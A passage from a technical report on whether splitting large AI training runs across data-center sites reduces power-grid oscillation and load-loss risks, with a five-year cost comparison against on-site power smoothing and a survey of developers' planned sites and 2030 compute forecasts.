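In a synchronous run, every site waits for the same exchange, so all of them pause together. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of Epoch AI's fiber ring, or 0.5% of a 4.8-second step, so the main components of the sites' power swings would be less than 2° out of phase. Only much faster components would be significantly out of phase.

With equal phases, the sum simplifies to the run's total amplitude times the average b of its sites, weighted by size. The run therefore affects the mode like one full-size site with that average b. Splitting helps if the average is closer to zero than b at the best single location, which is most likely when the sites are on opposite sides of a node.

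A training step that takes 4.8 seconds repeats at 0.21 Hz, which is within the 0.16 to 0.22 Hz range of an eastern grid mode NERC found, in which the Northeast swings against the South Atlantic states. The mode's average damping ratio is 9.7%, so it would amplify a push at its own frequency about five times. Epoch AI's sites stretch from Illinois to the Philadelphia area and Georgia, so some of their effects on the mode might cancel, but Epoch AI chose the sites for their spare power, not to produce this cancellation.

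Partial cancellation may also not be enough for the 10 GW run because of its size. If its power fell by 30% for 30% of each step, as at the example site, its total amplitude would be 1,550 MW. If the chips paused only for the 220-millisecond exchange between sites, the amplitude would still be about 270 MW. Matching the 100 MW amplitude of the Florida turbine would require cancelling 94% of the amplitude in the first case or 63% in the second.

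Cancellation can also disappear when the grid changes. According to WECC, Alberta often disconnects from the western grid during summer maintenance. One western mode then vanishes, and another drops in frequency and damping. A developer relying on cancellation would need the grid operator to monitor the modes, and would have to change the step length or the distribution of work when the modes shifted.

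The benefit is more certain near each site. Turbine shafts and voltage equipment close to a 500 MW site face a 150 MW swing instead of a 300 MW one. The smaller swing is still fifteen times ERCOT's proposed limit, so each site would need its own smoothing.

### A synchronous split over separate grids

The eastern, western and Texas grids are separate synchronous grids, so they share no oscillation modes. If the developer splits the 1 GW run evenly between two of them, each grid faces an amplitude of 77.5 MW regardless of the timing. This follows from the separation of the grids, and the simulations described above did not test it.

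The smaller swing might still occur on a more sensitive grid. In Ko and Zhu's 2026 study, the limit on the combined amplitude of four sites on a 6 GW test grid was 113 MW at the worst possible frequency and timing. The limit for seven sites on the 22 GW Australian model was only 122 MW, although that grid was almost four times as large. Dividing a swing by a grid's total demand is therefore a poor way to compare locations.

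The effect of step length depends on the grid. A run whose power swings at 0.21 Hz could excite both the eastern mode and a western mode that WECC puts at 0.20 to 0.30 Hz. In Texas, the third component of the swing could excite the grid's faster mode, but its amplitude at a 500 MW site would be only about 10 MW. Putting part of such a run in Texas could therefore help, despite the grid's small size.

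### Staggering the sites

Engineers could make two sites pause at different times, so that one draws more power while the other draws less. But in an ordinary synchronous run, each site needs the other's gradient before it can start its next step. If one site started half a cycle late, the two would end up taking turns, and the run would take about twice as long.

Staggering is more practical for separate jobs or for local-update training. The best offset depends on the mode. A half-step offset cancels the main component of the swing, but the components at twice the step rate add in full. In *Forced Oscillations*, the load spent equal time at high and low power and had no component at twice the step rate. The 1 GW example site has one with an amplitude of 91 MW.

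If each step takes 8 seconds, the main component is at 0.125 Hz, below the dominant American modes. The second component is at 0.25 Hz, the frequency of the Florida oscillation. A half-step offset would remove the main component, which is less dangerous, and leave the second unchanged. A quarter-step offset, or two seconds, would cancel the second component and cut the main one from 155 to 110 MW.

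The timing must also be precise. If two equal sites miss a half-step offset by 10% of a step, about 48 MW of the original 155 MW remains. If their b values have opposite signs, a half-step offset makes the swings add instead of cancel.

Groups of chips behind one connection point don't have the sign problem, because they have the same b for every mode. Staggering is therefore more dependable within one site than between distant ones. A developer could train several groups in the same data center with a local-update method and offset their pauses, without building a second site. Even if the pauses of eight equal groups drifted independently rather than being deliberately offset, the typical amplitude would fall from 155 to about 55 MW. The drawback is that local updates may reduce model quality.

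Groups that share a power supply may synchronize again. Le Roux Tardif (2026), in *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?*, analyzed jobs under a shared power cap, which slows all of them when their combined demand is high. A cap that reacts quickly tends to spread the jobs' power peaks apart, but a delay of more than half a training step can cause it to pull them together. Even under a fast cap, similar jobs can synchronize at a multiple of their step rate. The analysis uses theory and simulation without data from real sites, but engineers could check for the effect by monitoring each job's power.

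### Local-update training

If sites run many training steps without synchronizing, small differences in speed can cause their pauses to drift out of alignment. For 23 equal sites with random timing and equal b values of the same sign, the typical combined amplitude would be about a fifth of what it would be if they all paused together. If the signs differ, random timing loses any cancellation that an in-phase run would have had.

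Many local-update methods make all sites start each round together, which brings their pauses back into phase. If one site is 1% faster than another, they will be half a step apart after 50 steps and may be close together again after 100. But if they exchange weights every 24 steps, they never get a quarter of a step apart. This repeated realignment is a serious weakness because a resonance can build up within a few cycles. Random variation could separate the sites faster. Decoupled DiLoCo avoids the shared restart because its sites don't wait for one another.

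Partial alignment removes much of the benefit when there are many sites. Chaudhary, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Load Correlation in AI Data-Center-Dominated Power Systems*, give a formula for N equal loads whose fluctuations have a correlation of ρ:

combined swing = swing of one site × √(N × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ))

The combined swing of 23 sites is 4.8 times one site's swing with no correlation and 23 times with perfect correlation. A correlation of only 0.3 gives 13 times. Chaudhary and colleagues also simulated three data centers of 200 to 250 MW with a correlation of 0.4, and the grid's frequency dipped by as much as 0.15 Hz. They chose that correlation themselves, so the simulation doesn't show how correlated real sites are.

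Different step lengths may help more than random timing. In Ko and Zhu's 2026 study, power swings at each of four sites could have an amplitude of up to 28 MW under the worst frequency and timing. The limit rose to 72 MW with random frequencies and the worst timing, and to 94 MW when the timing was random too. The last two limits allow some violations, and the frequencies ranged from 0.01 to 0.2 Hz, a much wider range than one would expect among sites training the same model. Still, a developer using local updates could give the sites different batch sizes to keep their step lengths different.

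The occasional exchange of weights between sites can cause a larger ramp than any single training step. In Epoch AI's 10 GW design with an exchange every 500 steps, each transfer would take two minutes over links of 9.6 terabits per second. If all the chips waited and the sites' power fell by 30%, demand would drop by 3 GW every 40 minutes and then return just as suddenly. Sending the model in fragments while training continues would avoid this.

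### Crashes and broken links

Each 500 MW site has ramps half as large as the original site's, but a synchronous run can make them happen at the same time. If one site crashes, the others finish their current step and wait for a gradient that never arrives. Software can limit this pause by quickly dropping the missing site from the run. Otherwise, most of the run's power swing reaches the grid within a few seconds, as it would at a single campus.

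A broken fiber link could have the same effect even if every site still had power. In the 10 GW design, all 23 sites could go idle within one 4.8-second step. A 30% fall in demand would remove 3 GW, and stopping the job entirely could remove 5 GW if the chips use half the power. The July 2026 load loss in Virginia was of similar size, at roughly 3,000 MW according to Henry or about 3,800 MW according to PJM.

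Even with a second route around Epoch AI's ring, the chips may pause while the software switches to it. Chip power floors suit this kind of failure because the chips still have power. With local-update training, the sites can keep computing while engineers repair the link. Splitting a synchronous run over separate grids would limit how much load each grid loses, but one network failure could disturb all of them at once.

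### Load loss

Splitting helps more clearly with load loss caused by voltage dips, provided the sites are in different electrical areas. With half of the 1 GW run in each area, a single fault is unlikely to disconnect more than 500 MW. Staggering and local updates don't affect this loss, because it depends on voltage and protective equipment, not on when the chips pause.

Splitting a run between two sites in the same area does almost nothing for grid stability. In Virginia in July 2026, one faulty line led to disconnections in two counties. Yazdanpanah (2025) reports partial disconnections in several parts of Far West Texas, where the same voltage dip may cut one load by 10% and another by 40%. The developer therefore needs a study of which sites one fault can affect, because the distance between sites is not enough to tell.

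Splitting could also move load into an area that is already close to its limit. Suppose one area in Texas has 1,000 MW of vulnerable computing load and another has 3,000 MW. Adding a vulnerable 1,000 MW site to the first would bring it to 2,000 MW, well below ERCOT's 3,200 MW threshold. Splitting it evenly between them would raise the second to 3,500 MW and could lead to restrictions.

The run can usually continue when a site switches to backup power. If the backup fails, a synchronous run may pause at every site, so losing one 500 MW site could also cut demand at the other by 150 MW. If the sites are on separate grids, a fault on one grid could then reduce demand on the other.

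## Comparing the cost of smoothing with the cost of splitting

The power draw of each half of a split 1 GW run still swings by 150 MW, and rack storage and power floors cost the same per chip at any site. A developer who splits a run therefore still has to pay for most of the smoothing, on top of the cost of the network, slower training and extra staff.

The estimates below cover 1, 5 and 10 GW of IT power over five years and ignore interest and tax, except where a source's annual figures include them. At 1 GW, the split run uses two 500 MW sites 1,000 km apart. At 10 GW, it uses Epoch AI's ring of 23 sites, and at 5 GW, it uses a ring with about half as many.

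### What a gigawatt costs now

Epoch AI estimated that its 10 GW design of October 2025 would cost $90 billion for buildings and $150 billion for server racks. Cooling and other overhead use part of the 10 GW, leaving about 7.4 GW of IT power. The total of $240 billion is therefore about $32 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

More recent estimates are higher, mainly because of the servers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), published a month later, gives $44 billion per gigawatt of server power but about $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power. Two prices quoted for the same building can therefore differ by almost half.

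*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a 1 GW campus costs $41 billion. A sixth of the power goes to cooling and other overhead, so the cost per gigawatt of IT power is about $49 billion. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) uses $50 billion. *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* (Mujtaba) reports that the chairman of Foxconn, which builds AI servers, expects a site with NVIDIA's new Vera Rubin chips to cost up to $47 billion per gigawatt. About $32 billion of that would pay for 3,557 racks.

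*图解｜建造并运营一座数据中心有多“烧钱”？* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's cost model by the Chinese financial site 金融界, puts the cost of 1 GW of the older GB200 racks at nearly $38 billion. This comparison uses $38 billion as the low case and $50 billion as the high case.

A one-gigawatt site with the newest chips may cost more than $50 billion. NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) put the company's potential revenue per gigawatt at $18 billion for the Hopper generation, $25 billion for Blackwell and $40 billion for Vera Rubin. *How Much Does It Cost To Build A Data Center?* (Loynds, 2026) gives construction costs of $10 million to $20 million per megawatt, or $10 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt. Adding these to the Vera Rubin figure would bring the total to $50 billion to $60 billion. However, the $40 billion assumes that the customer also buys NVIDIA's networking equipment and specialized inference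 chips, and a training site could do without the inference chips.

### The inputs

| Input | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Investment per GW | $38 billion | $50 billion |
| Rack storage per GW | $0.35 billion | $0.70 billion |
| Site batteries per GW | None | $0.50 billion |
| Electricity price | 6.67 cents per kWh | 9.64 cents per kWh |
| Computing lost to smoothing | None | 1% |
| Replacement of all storage within five years | None | Once |
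| Network for 1, 5 and 10 GW | $0.1, $1.5 and $3 billion | Same |
| Slower training in a split run | 2% | 5% |
| Extra staff, maintenance and spares per GW | $40 million a year | $160 million a year |
| Computing wasted by oversized batches in a split run | None | 5% |

The low cost estimate for rack storage is the price of the Stanford prototype's parts. The high estimate is double that, to allow for assembly and installation.

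Site batteries have become cheaper. Energy-Storage.news' *Battery storage system prices continue to fall sharply* (2025) gives average prices of $219 per kWh in the United States and $117 worldwide. A 600 MWh battery would cost $131 million at the US average, or $70 million at the global average.

Actual spending can be much higher. According to Electrek's *SpaceX’s xAI just bought another $269M of Tesla Megapacks*, xAI has spent roughly $1 billion on Tesla's large batteries since 2024 and is aiming for 2 GW of computing. Dividing the spending by that target gives the high case of $500 million per gigawatt. This probably overstates the cost of smoothing, because the batteries also support xAI's own gas generation and some of the reported totals cover everything the company bought from Tesla.

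Both cases include a 90% power floor on the chips, which raised energy use by 10.5% in Choukse and colleagues' simulation. For a site that draws a full gigawatt all year, the extra energy is:

1 GW × 10.5% × 8,760 hours ≈ 0.92 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year

0.92 TWh × $60 per MWh ≈ $55 million a year

This is an upper limit at that price, since the site averages less than 1 GW and needs the floor only while it trains. The bill rises to $61 million in the low case, which uses the Texas industrial price for December 2025 from YCharts' *Texas Electric Utility Industrial Retail Price* (2026). It comes to $89 million in the high case, which uses the national industrial average for August 2026 from the federal government's price survey, EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026).

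Google's compiler change reduced performance by less than 1%, so the high case assumes a 1% loss. It also assumes one complete replacement of the storage, because some operators have had to replace worn-out batteries early.

The high case for the split run uses Epoch AI's 5% budget for synchronization, which is slightly more than the loss in NVIDIA's run between Chicago and Virginia. The low case of 2% assumes that the chips keep computing during a little over half of the synchronization. Both cases count each 1% of lost computing as a cost of 1% of the investment.

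The network for 10 GW costs slightly more than the $2.7 billion upper estimate for Epoch AI's design, which has less IT power. The 5 GW figure is the 10 GW cost divided by two.

The summary in 金融界 puts labor at $40 million a year and maintenance at $120 million for 1 GW. In the low case, splitting raises both by a quarter to cover duplicated staff and spare parts. In the high case it doubles them, which is probably too pessimistic for two large sites but less so for many small ones.

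The 5% for oversized batches is a rough allowance for a split run that needs larger batches than a single site would use. The cost of local-update training is given separately below.

### The result at 1, 5 and 10 GW

The table gives five-year costs in billions of dollars. Both routes pay the smoothing cost, and only the split run pays the additional cost.

| IT power | Case | Smoothing | Additional cost of splitting | Total for split run |
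|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | Low | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 1 GW | High | 3.3 | 5.9 | 9.2 |
| 5 GW | Low | 3.3 | 6.3 | 9.6 |
| 5 GW | High | 16.7 | 30.5 | 47.2 |
| 10 GW | Low | 6.6 | 12.6 | 19.2 |
| 10 GW | High | 33.4 | 61.0 | 94.4 |

If both routes open on the same date, a single site is cheaper in every row. Smoothing costs 1.7% of the investment in the low case and 6.7% in the high case. Splitting adds roughly another 3% to 12%.

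The ranking could change if smaller sites didn't need smoothing. At 1 GW, a developer facing the high smoothing cost and the low splitting cost would then save about $2 billion by splitting. But under ERCOT's proposed 10 MW limit, only sites of up to 33 MW could operate without smoothing. The developer would need about 30 such sites for 1 GW and 300 for 10 GW, and running them would cost far more than the low splitting cost assumes.

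The table scales smoothing costs in proportion to site size, although a fixed 10 MW limit is much harder for a large site to meet. With a 90% floor and the prototype's tested settings, a 10 GW site's power draw would still swing by 40 to 80 MW. A battery response eight times slower would reduce this to 10 MW or less. The prototype's battery has spare capacity, so the slower response would probably need few extra batteries. Still, nobody has shown that an operator can hold a 10 GW load steady to within 0.1%.

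A developer can also spend more on fiber to reduce the slowdown, and for the two-site run this would be worth the money. Raising the link from 1.1 to 6 petabits per second would add roughly $120 million to $170 million at the prices used earlier. If computing and synchronization did not overlap at all, the faster link would cut the slowdown from 5% to about 1.1%, a gain worth $1.5 billion on a $38 billion investment.

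### What a month of delay costs

If a developer writes off a $24 billion cluster over five years, each idle month wastes $400 million. At current prices, the same sum gives:

$38 billion ÷ 60 months ≈ $0.63 billion a month

$50 billion ÷ 60 months ≈ $0.83 billion a month

Spreading the cost over five years overstates the annual cost of the buildings, but the sum also leaves out the cost of capital. Epoch AI's model spreads the cost of buildings over a longer life and includes the cost of capital. Its capital costs come to about $7.6 billion a year, or again $0.63 billion a month. Foxconn's chairman puts hardware depreciation at six times a $1.3 billion annual power bill, which comes to $0.65 billion a month.

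Server lifespan makes a larger difference. In Epoch AI's model, the total annual cost rises from $8.5 billion to $13 billion if IT equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. Subtracting about $0.9 billion of annual operating costs and dividing by twelve gives a cost of between $0.5 billion and $1 billion for an idle month.

Another way to price delay is by the revenue the chips would have earned. Modo Energy's *The $10-billion dollar case for on-site gas at data centers* (2026) finds contracts worth $9.7 million to $25 million per megawatt per year. At those rates, a month's delay at 1 GW would lose $0.8 billion to $2.1 billion of revenue, less about $50 million saved on energy. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues assume a conservative rent of about $12 billion per gigawatt per year, but say large clusters available soon can rent for up to $50 billion, or $4.2 billion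 a month.

These sums apply if the chips are already on site and would otherwise sit idle. A developer who learns of the delay early may be able to install them elsewhere. In Epoch AI's model, the idle building alone would cost about $0.12 billion a month, less than a fifth of the full amount. Large sites also open in stages, so a stability problem may delay only the latest stage.

### How much delay would justify splitting

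Suppose a stability requirement would delay the single site but not the split run. The break-even delay is:

months = additional cost of splitting ÷ cost of one month of delay

At 1 GW, the break-even is 1.7 months in the low case ($1.06 billion ÷ $0.63 billion) and 7.1 months in the high case ($5.9 billion ÷ $0.83 billion). At 5 and 10 GW it is almost the same, at 2.0 to 7.3 months, because the costs of splitting and delay both grow roughly in proportion to size.

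The same calculation converts delay into lost training efficiency. One month is a sixtieth of five years, so a one-month delay is equivalent to losing 1.7% of the computing throughout that period, whatever the cluster's price. If a site in Texas misses a quarterly study deadline and opens three months late, the developer loses as much as it would by running the cluster 5% slower for five years.

Local-update training looks expensive when compared with the cost of delay. For two sites, the extra 15% of computing costs as much as nine months of delay. For 23 sites, Epoch AI's rule gives an 80% penalty, which costs as much as four years of delay. If the penalty disappears for larger models, local updates could become cheaper than synchronous training.

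The estimates may overstate the cost of splitting, because they assume that the chips spend all five years on split training runs. If those runs took only 100 days a year, and each site did independent work for the rest of the year, the losses from slower training and oversized batches would fall by 73%. The break-even delay would then be 0.8 months in the low case and 2.7 months in the high case.

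High rents favor splitting only if computing is unusually scarce now and will become cheaper later. If a month's delay costs $2.1 billion, the break-even at 1 GW falls to between half a month and three months, but that range comes from valuing the delayed month at today's rent and the lost computing at what the hardware cost. A developer who expects rents to stay high should use the same high value for both, and a month is then worth 1.7% of computing again.

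The split run also has to start earlier for any of this to matter. Epoch AI reports that connection requests of 200 MW or more take over 55 months to process. Both halves of the example site, and all 23 sites in the 10 GW design, are above 200 MW, so splitting would not move them into a faster category, though some could connect sooner because of their location. Most of that wait has more to do with grid capacity than stability.

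Even small differences in construction speed could outweigh everything in the cost table. In Epoch AI's data, large sites take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW of facility power. That 31-month range is more than four times the longest break-even delay.

On-site generation may be a cheaper way to avoid a wait. Modo Energy puts gas power at $125 per MWh and grid power at $66. For a constant 1 GW, the difference is about $517 million a year, less than the cost of leaving the cluster idle for one month. The developer would also need larger batteries to run without the grid, at around $200 million to $240 million, and would risk damaging its turbines. Even so, a developer facing a long delay should price this option before deciding to split.

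### The inputs that decide the answer

The table starts from the low case at 1 GW, where splitting adds $1.06 billion, and changes one input at a time. The last column converts each change to months of delay, at $0.63 billion a month.

| Change | Effect on additional cost of splitting | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity costs twice as much | None | None |
| Storage wears out every year | None | None |
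| Network costs twice as much | +$0.1 billion | 0.2 months |
| Staff and maintenance costs double instead of rising by a quarter | +$0.6 billion | 0.9 months |
| Training is 5% slower instead of 2% | +$1.1 billion | 1.8 months |
| Larger batches waste 5% of the computing | +$1.9 billion | 3.0 months |
| Local updates need 15% more computing, replacing the 2% slowdown | +$4.9 billion | 7.8 months |
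| Split runs take only 100 days a year | −$0.6 billion | −0.9 months |
| Smaller sites need no smoothing | −$0.7 billion | −1.0 months |

Electricity and battery prices affect the budget but hardly affect the choice between smoothing and splitting, since both need much the same equipment. Wear inside the data center hardly affects the choice either. Splitting doesn't reduce the power swing in any individual rack, so batteries and power supplies would wear out just as fast at two sites as at one.

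Wear could still be a serious expense. If operators had to replace the rack storage every six months, the nine extra sets would cost about $3.2 billion per gigawatt over five years, nearly five times the total low-case cost of smoothing. A developer with this problem should fix the storage first, because the storage at each of the split sites would have the same fault.

The comparison depends most on how much computing is lost to splitting, how often the developer trains across sites, and the difference in opening dates. A developer can measure the lost computing in advance on an existing cluster. Opening dates are harder to predict, and an error of a few months can reverse the result.

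### Where a price comparison fails

The single-site route has no cost to compare if the grid operator refuses to connect the site at any price, or if it permits only part of the load and no available equipment would lift the limit. The developer must then split the run, train a smaller model or move the whole site to a stronger connection point.

When a shared limit temporarily holds a 1 GW site to 540 MW, as in the earlier Texas example, the idle 46% costs about $0.29 billion a month. Splitting at the low-case cost would pay for itself if it avoided about four months of the restriction. Changing the site's protection settings would probably be much cheaper, but the operator might still keep the restriction because of other sites in the group.

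At 10 GW, transmission capacity may rule out a single site. Epoch AI notes that even the strongest transmission corridors in the United States, with two 765-kilovolt circuits, carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances. A developer who can't bring enough power to one place has to split the run across sites, regardless of what smoothing costs.

The developer's costs also leave out damage to other people's equipment. An unsmoothed site might look cheaper to the developer if the owner of a nearby power plant pays for a cracked turbine shaft. Limits on power swings make the developer bear more of that cost, but through a technical requirement instead of a charge for the damage.

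There is also no good estimate of what flexibility is worth. Epoch AI points out that a single campus can run any training method designed for separate sites, while separate sites can't efficiently run methods that need constant communication. A new method of that kind could make a split cluster much less valuable. But a developer with several sites can keep adding more after the original campus runs out of power or land.

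## What developers are building and what it means for compute forecasts

Training at a single site with smoothed power draw would be cheaper than splitting the run across several sites, if both options could open on the same date. Developers are still building very large single sites, but some are also linking their sites with fiber, which would let them split runs later.

### Planned sites of up to 2.3 GW

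Epoch AI tracks five planned sites with more than 1.5 GW of IT power each. The last column shows how much each site's power draw would swing if the site ran one synchronous job without smoothing and its draw fell by 30% at each pause, as at the example site.

| Site | Planned IT power | Expected completion | Power swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 MW | 2028 | 679 MW |
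| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,925 MW | 2028 | 578 MW |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | 1,750 MW | 2028 | 525 MW |
| Meta Hyperion | 1,632 MW | 2028 | 490 MW |
| Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW | 2027 | 459 MW |

Each of these swings would be more than twice the Florida turbine's 200 MW. Epoch AI lists a planned site only after construction has started, so the developers evidently don't expect power swings to stop them. They may plan to smooth the load or divide each site among several jobs. None of the five sites is in Texas, where ERCOT has proposed its 10 MW limit.

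According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and sites belonging to Google, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have each held it. That record has grown about 3.3 times a year, while the record for power has grown only 2.3 times a year, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

If the power record kept doubling every ten months, it would reach about 3.6 GW by May 2028, but the largest site on the list would have only 2.3 GW. A developer could still start a bigger site in time, since Epoch AI notes that large sites can go from empty land to operation in less than two years. Growth could also slow if power, equipment or money runs short.

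### Microsoft's linked sites

Microsoft opened its Fairwater site in Atlanta in October 2025 and connected it by dedicated fiber to the Fairwater site in Wisconsin and to older supercomputers. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space available at a single facility. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* explains that the company built the second site so far from the first because land and power were easier to find that way.

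The announcements are less clear about whether one training run spans the sites. Alistair Speirs, a Microsoft manager, described "a network of sites supporting that one job". But Microsoft's Wisconsin site had no operating capacity in late January 2026, according to Epoch AI's data. WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026) reports that Microsoft finished its first data center there only in June. Speirs must have been describing either a plan or work that Atlanta shared with older sites.

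Neither announcement names a model trained at both Fairwater sites or gives the bandwidth between them. Microsoft also wants to move other work around the network, such as fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation. The fiber would be useful for these jobs even if no training run ever spanned two sites.

Microsoft deployed 120,000 miles of fiber for the network, partly by laying new cable and partly by repurposing cable it had acquired years earlier. That increased the company's total fiber mileage by more than a quarter in one year.

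Microsoft deals with grid stability separately, inside each site. To reduce power oscillations, it developed filler workloads, power thresholds that the chips enforce themselves, and on-site energy storage. It presents the second site as a way to get around limited power and space, and doesn't mention steadier power draw as a benefit. The Atlanta and Wisconsin sites are both on the Eastern grid, so a synchronous run across them could still excite the same oscillation modes.

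The Atlanta site is also relevant to load loss, because its chips have no UPS or on-site generators. Microsoft left them out because it considers the local grid reliable enough to provide power 99.99% of the time. This saves money and construction time, but a voltage dip that the servers can't tolerate may stop the chips outright. That availability allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year, ten times as much as Microsoft allows at Joulent's campus in West Texas. Microsoft therefore seems willing to accept lower reliability at some AI sites to start them sooner.

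### Google's training runs

*Gemini* (2023) describes how Google trained Gemini Ultra in 2023 across several data centers, combining large groups of TPU chips called SuperPods. Google used synchronous data parallelism between the SuperPods, as Epoch AI's 10 GW design does. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google used the same basic method for that model, with groups of 8,960 newer chips.

*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) puts the goodput of the Gemini 2.5 run at 93%. Goodput is the rate of useful progress after subtracting time lost to failures. A similar measure for the first Gemini was 97%, but that run was smaller, so the difference is weak evidence about the effect of distance.

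Hardware failures interrupted the Gemini 2.5 run several times an hour. Google's software continued the run with fewer chips, so each interruption lasted tens of seconds instead of ten minutes or more. Training then ran at about 97% of normal speed until the missing chips recovered. Similar software could help a multi-site run continue when a power problem takes part of a site offline.

These runs show that a frontier model can train across data centers, but the data centers may have been close together. Epoch AI estimates that Gemini 2.5's training run used 2 to 20 groups of chips and drew 20 to 200 MW, with a central estimate of 40 MW. It suspects the chips were in two to four nearby buildings, possibly all on Google's campus in New Albany, Ohio. If those buildings shared a grid connection, the run was not multi-site training as defined here. A 40 MW run would also have fit at one site,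 so a power shortage probably didn't force Google to split it.

Google tested Decoupled DiLoCo over real distances, across four American regions. Google DeepMind (2026) calls the method practical for "production-level" training, but the test model was far smaller than the one in Epoch AI's 10 GW design.

### What other developers could combine

Epoch AI's site data show how much larger a training run could be if a developer combined its sites. The data list Anthropic as the only user of New Carlisle, Colossus 1, and Amazon's Madison Mega Site and Ridgeland. Together, these four sites had the equivalent of about 1.8 million H100 chips by September 2026, based partly on projections from June. That is 2.2 times the capacity of New Carlisle alone.

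OpenAI's Stargate project is even more spread out, with seven American sites. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* summarizes an April 2026 projection that these sites will exceed 9 GW in total by 2029, or about 1.3 GW each on average. A 4 GW run would have to span several of them. Meta and xAI also have more than one large site.

Owning several sites is poor evidence of multi-site training, because a developer can use them for separate runs, experiments or inference. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training, experiments and inference each used roughly a third of AI's power. A technical report that names the model, the sites and the training method would be better evidence.

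### Why developers would split a run

Most published reasons for splitting training across sites concern power supply. The head of NextEra, the largest American utility, has said that some locations could readily support 1 GW but that 5 GW would "take some work". Epoch AI also quotes Mark Zuckerberg as saying that Meta would probably build larger clusters if it could get the energy.

Spare grid capacity tends to be scattered. Epoch AI cites a 2025 study by Norris and colleagues, which found that the existing American grid has room for 76 GW of new data centers if they cut their power use for about 22 hours a year. A training run split across sites could suit these conditions, because the other sites could keep training while one was off.

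Utilities have a financial reason to prefer several smaller customers. To serve one very large data center, they may need new lines and power plants, and they could be left with the cost if demand for AI fell or the developer went bankrupt. With smaller sites in different regions, they would need less new infrastructure and could replace a lost customer more easily. Long connection queues and limited transmission capacity are further reasons to split training across sites.

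Epoch AI lists grid stability fourth among its six reasons and discusses it only briefly. It expects inference and research workloads to be less predictable than training. This is more convincing for changes over minutes or hours than for faster ones, because inference lacks the rapid swings of training. Epoch AI mentions grid investment and closer coordination as remedies, but a single site could use these too.

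Epoch AI also cites the April 2025 blackout in Spain as an example of the risk. The comparison is weak because the blackout began with a loss of 2.2 GW of generation, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. When a data center disconnects, the grid loses demand instead, so the immediate effect is too much supply rather than too little.

Permitting can favor either a single site or multiple sites. A developer with 23 sites needs many more local approvals than one with a single 10 GW campus, but one refusal would remove only a few percent of the planned computing instead of stopping the whole project.

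Epoch AI expects developers to prefer large campuses and to split training runs across sites only when they have to, which it thinks will happen above about 10 GW. That threshold may not be firm, since the developer Crusoe says its planned 1.8 GW campus in Wyoming could eventually grow to 10 GW.

### Projects refused or delayed

Jensen and colleagues claim that grid instability has led to refusals, and cite a rejected 100 MW campus. This was probably a project in Tarboro, North Carolina, where the town council voted 6–1 against a special use permit in 2025. Data Center Frontier's *Community Watch* describes the vote without mentioning power swings or grid stability.

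Baxtel's *Energy Storage Solutions* describes the Tarboro plan as eight "mobile" data centers with a total capacity of 300 MW. Four of them were 25 MW each, which might explain the 100 MW figure. On-site gas generators would have supplied the power, alongside a 250 MW battery. Residents had organized a petition against the project, and council members indicated that they hadn't done enough research.

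If Tarboro is the project in question, it doesn't support the claim. A site with its own generators and a battery almost as large as its load is also unlikely to be refused for destabilizing the grid.

Local opposition has stopped other projects for reasons unrelated to grid stability. In College Station, Texas, the city council unanimously rejected a land sale for a 600 MW data center after residents complained about noise, demand on utilities, property values and health. Data Center Frontier also cites an estimate by Data Center Watch that local opposition had blocked or delayed more than $64 billion of American projects.

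In Matthews, North Carolina, developers withdrew a proposal after the mayor told them the council would reject it unanimously. Fortune (2026) reports that the mayor described the messages from residents as "999 to one against". A project in Hermantown, Minnesota, was on hold because of a dispute over its environmental review. In Wake County, North Carolina, residents raised grid reliability as a concern about a proposed 250 MW site, along with electricity costs, pollution and noise.

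It is not unusual for developers to cancel or shrink a project, whatever the cause. In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), Uptime Institute expects developers to build only half of the proposed data centers above 100 MW, and only half of those to reach their planned capacity. It concludes that data centers will actively use about 25% of the planned power. That may be too low, because it seems to leave out the power used by sites that are built but fall short. If those sites reached half of their planned capacity on average, the total would be 37.5%.

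Joulent's campus in West Texas is still the best example of a stability-related delay, but the extra engineering there is for a site that generates its own power, so it may not apply to a training site on the public grid.

### Forecasts for 2030

In *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), Epoch AI and the power research institute EPRI forecast that the largest training runs would draw 4 to 16 GW by 2030. They based this on three trends. The computing used for frontier training would grow 4 to 5 times a year, leading chips would become about 40% more efficient each year, and runs would last 10% to 20% longer each year. Using middle values:

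growth in power = 4.5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.15) ≈ 2.8 times a year

The published range for growth in power use is 2.2 to 2.9 times a year. The lower end is close to the historical trend. At the upper end, developers respond to limits on how long a training run can last by building larger clusters even faster. Epoch AI points out that they might instead accept slower growth in computing, which would reduce the power needed.

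The forecast doesn't depend on multi-site training, although Epoch AI mentions that using several sites could let runs grow beyond the power available at one. The forecast also doesn't model limits on power supply in detail, and Epoch AI warns that the upper end may not be feasible, so it describes what developers would want if current trends continued. In an earlier analysis that did examine power limits, Epoch AI concluded that training compute could grow fourfold each year through 2030, which would require more than 5 GW.

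Recent site data suggest that much of the 4 to 16 GW range could fit on one campus. If the single-site record kept doubling every ten months from 1,037 MW in November 2026, it would pass 4 GW in mid-2028 and 16 GW in early 2030. The planned sites imply slower growth, doubling about every 16 months between now and mid-2028. At that rate, the largest site would have about 7 GW by mid-2030, enough for only the lower part of the range. These simple extrapolations don't account for a shortage of transmission lines or refused grid connections.

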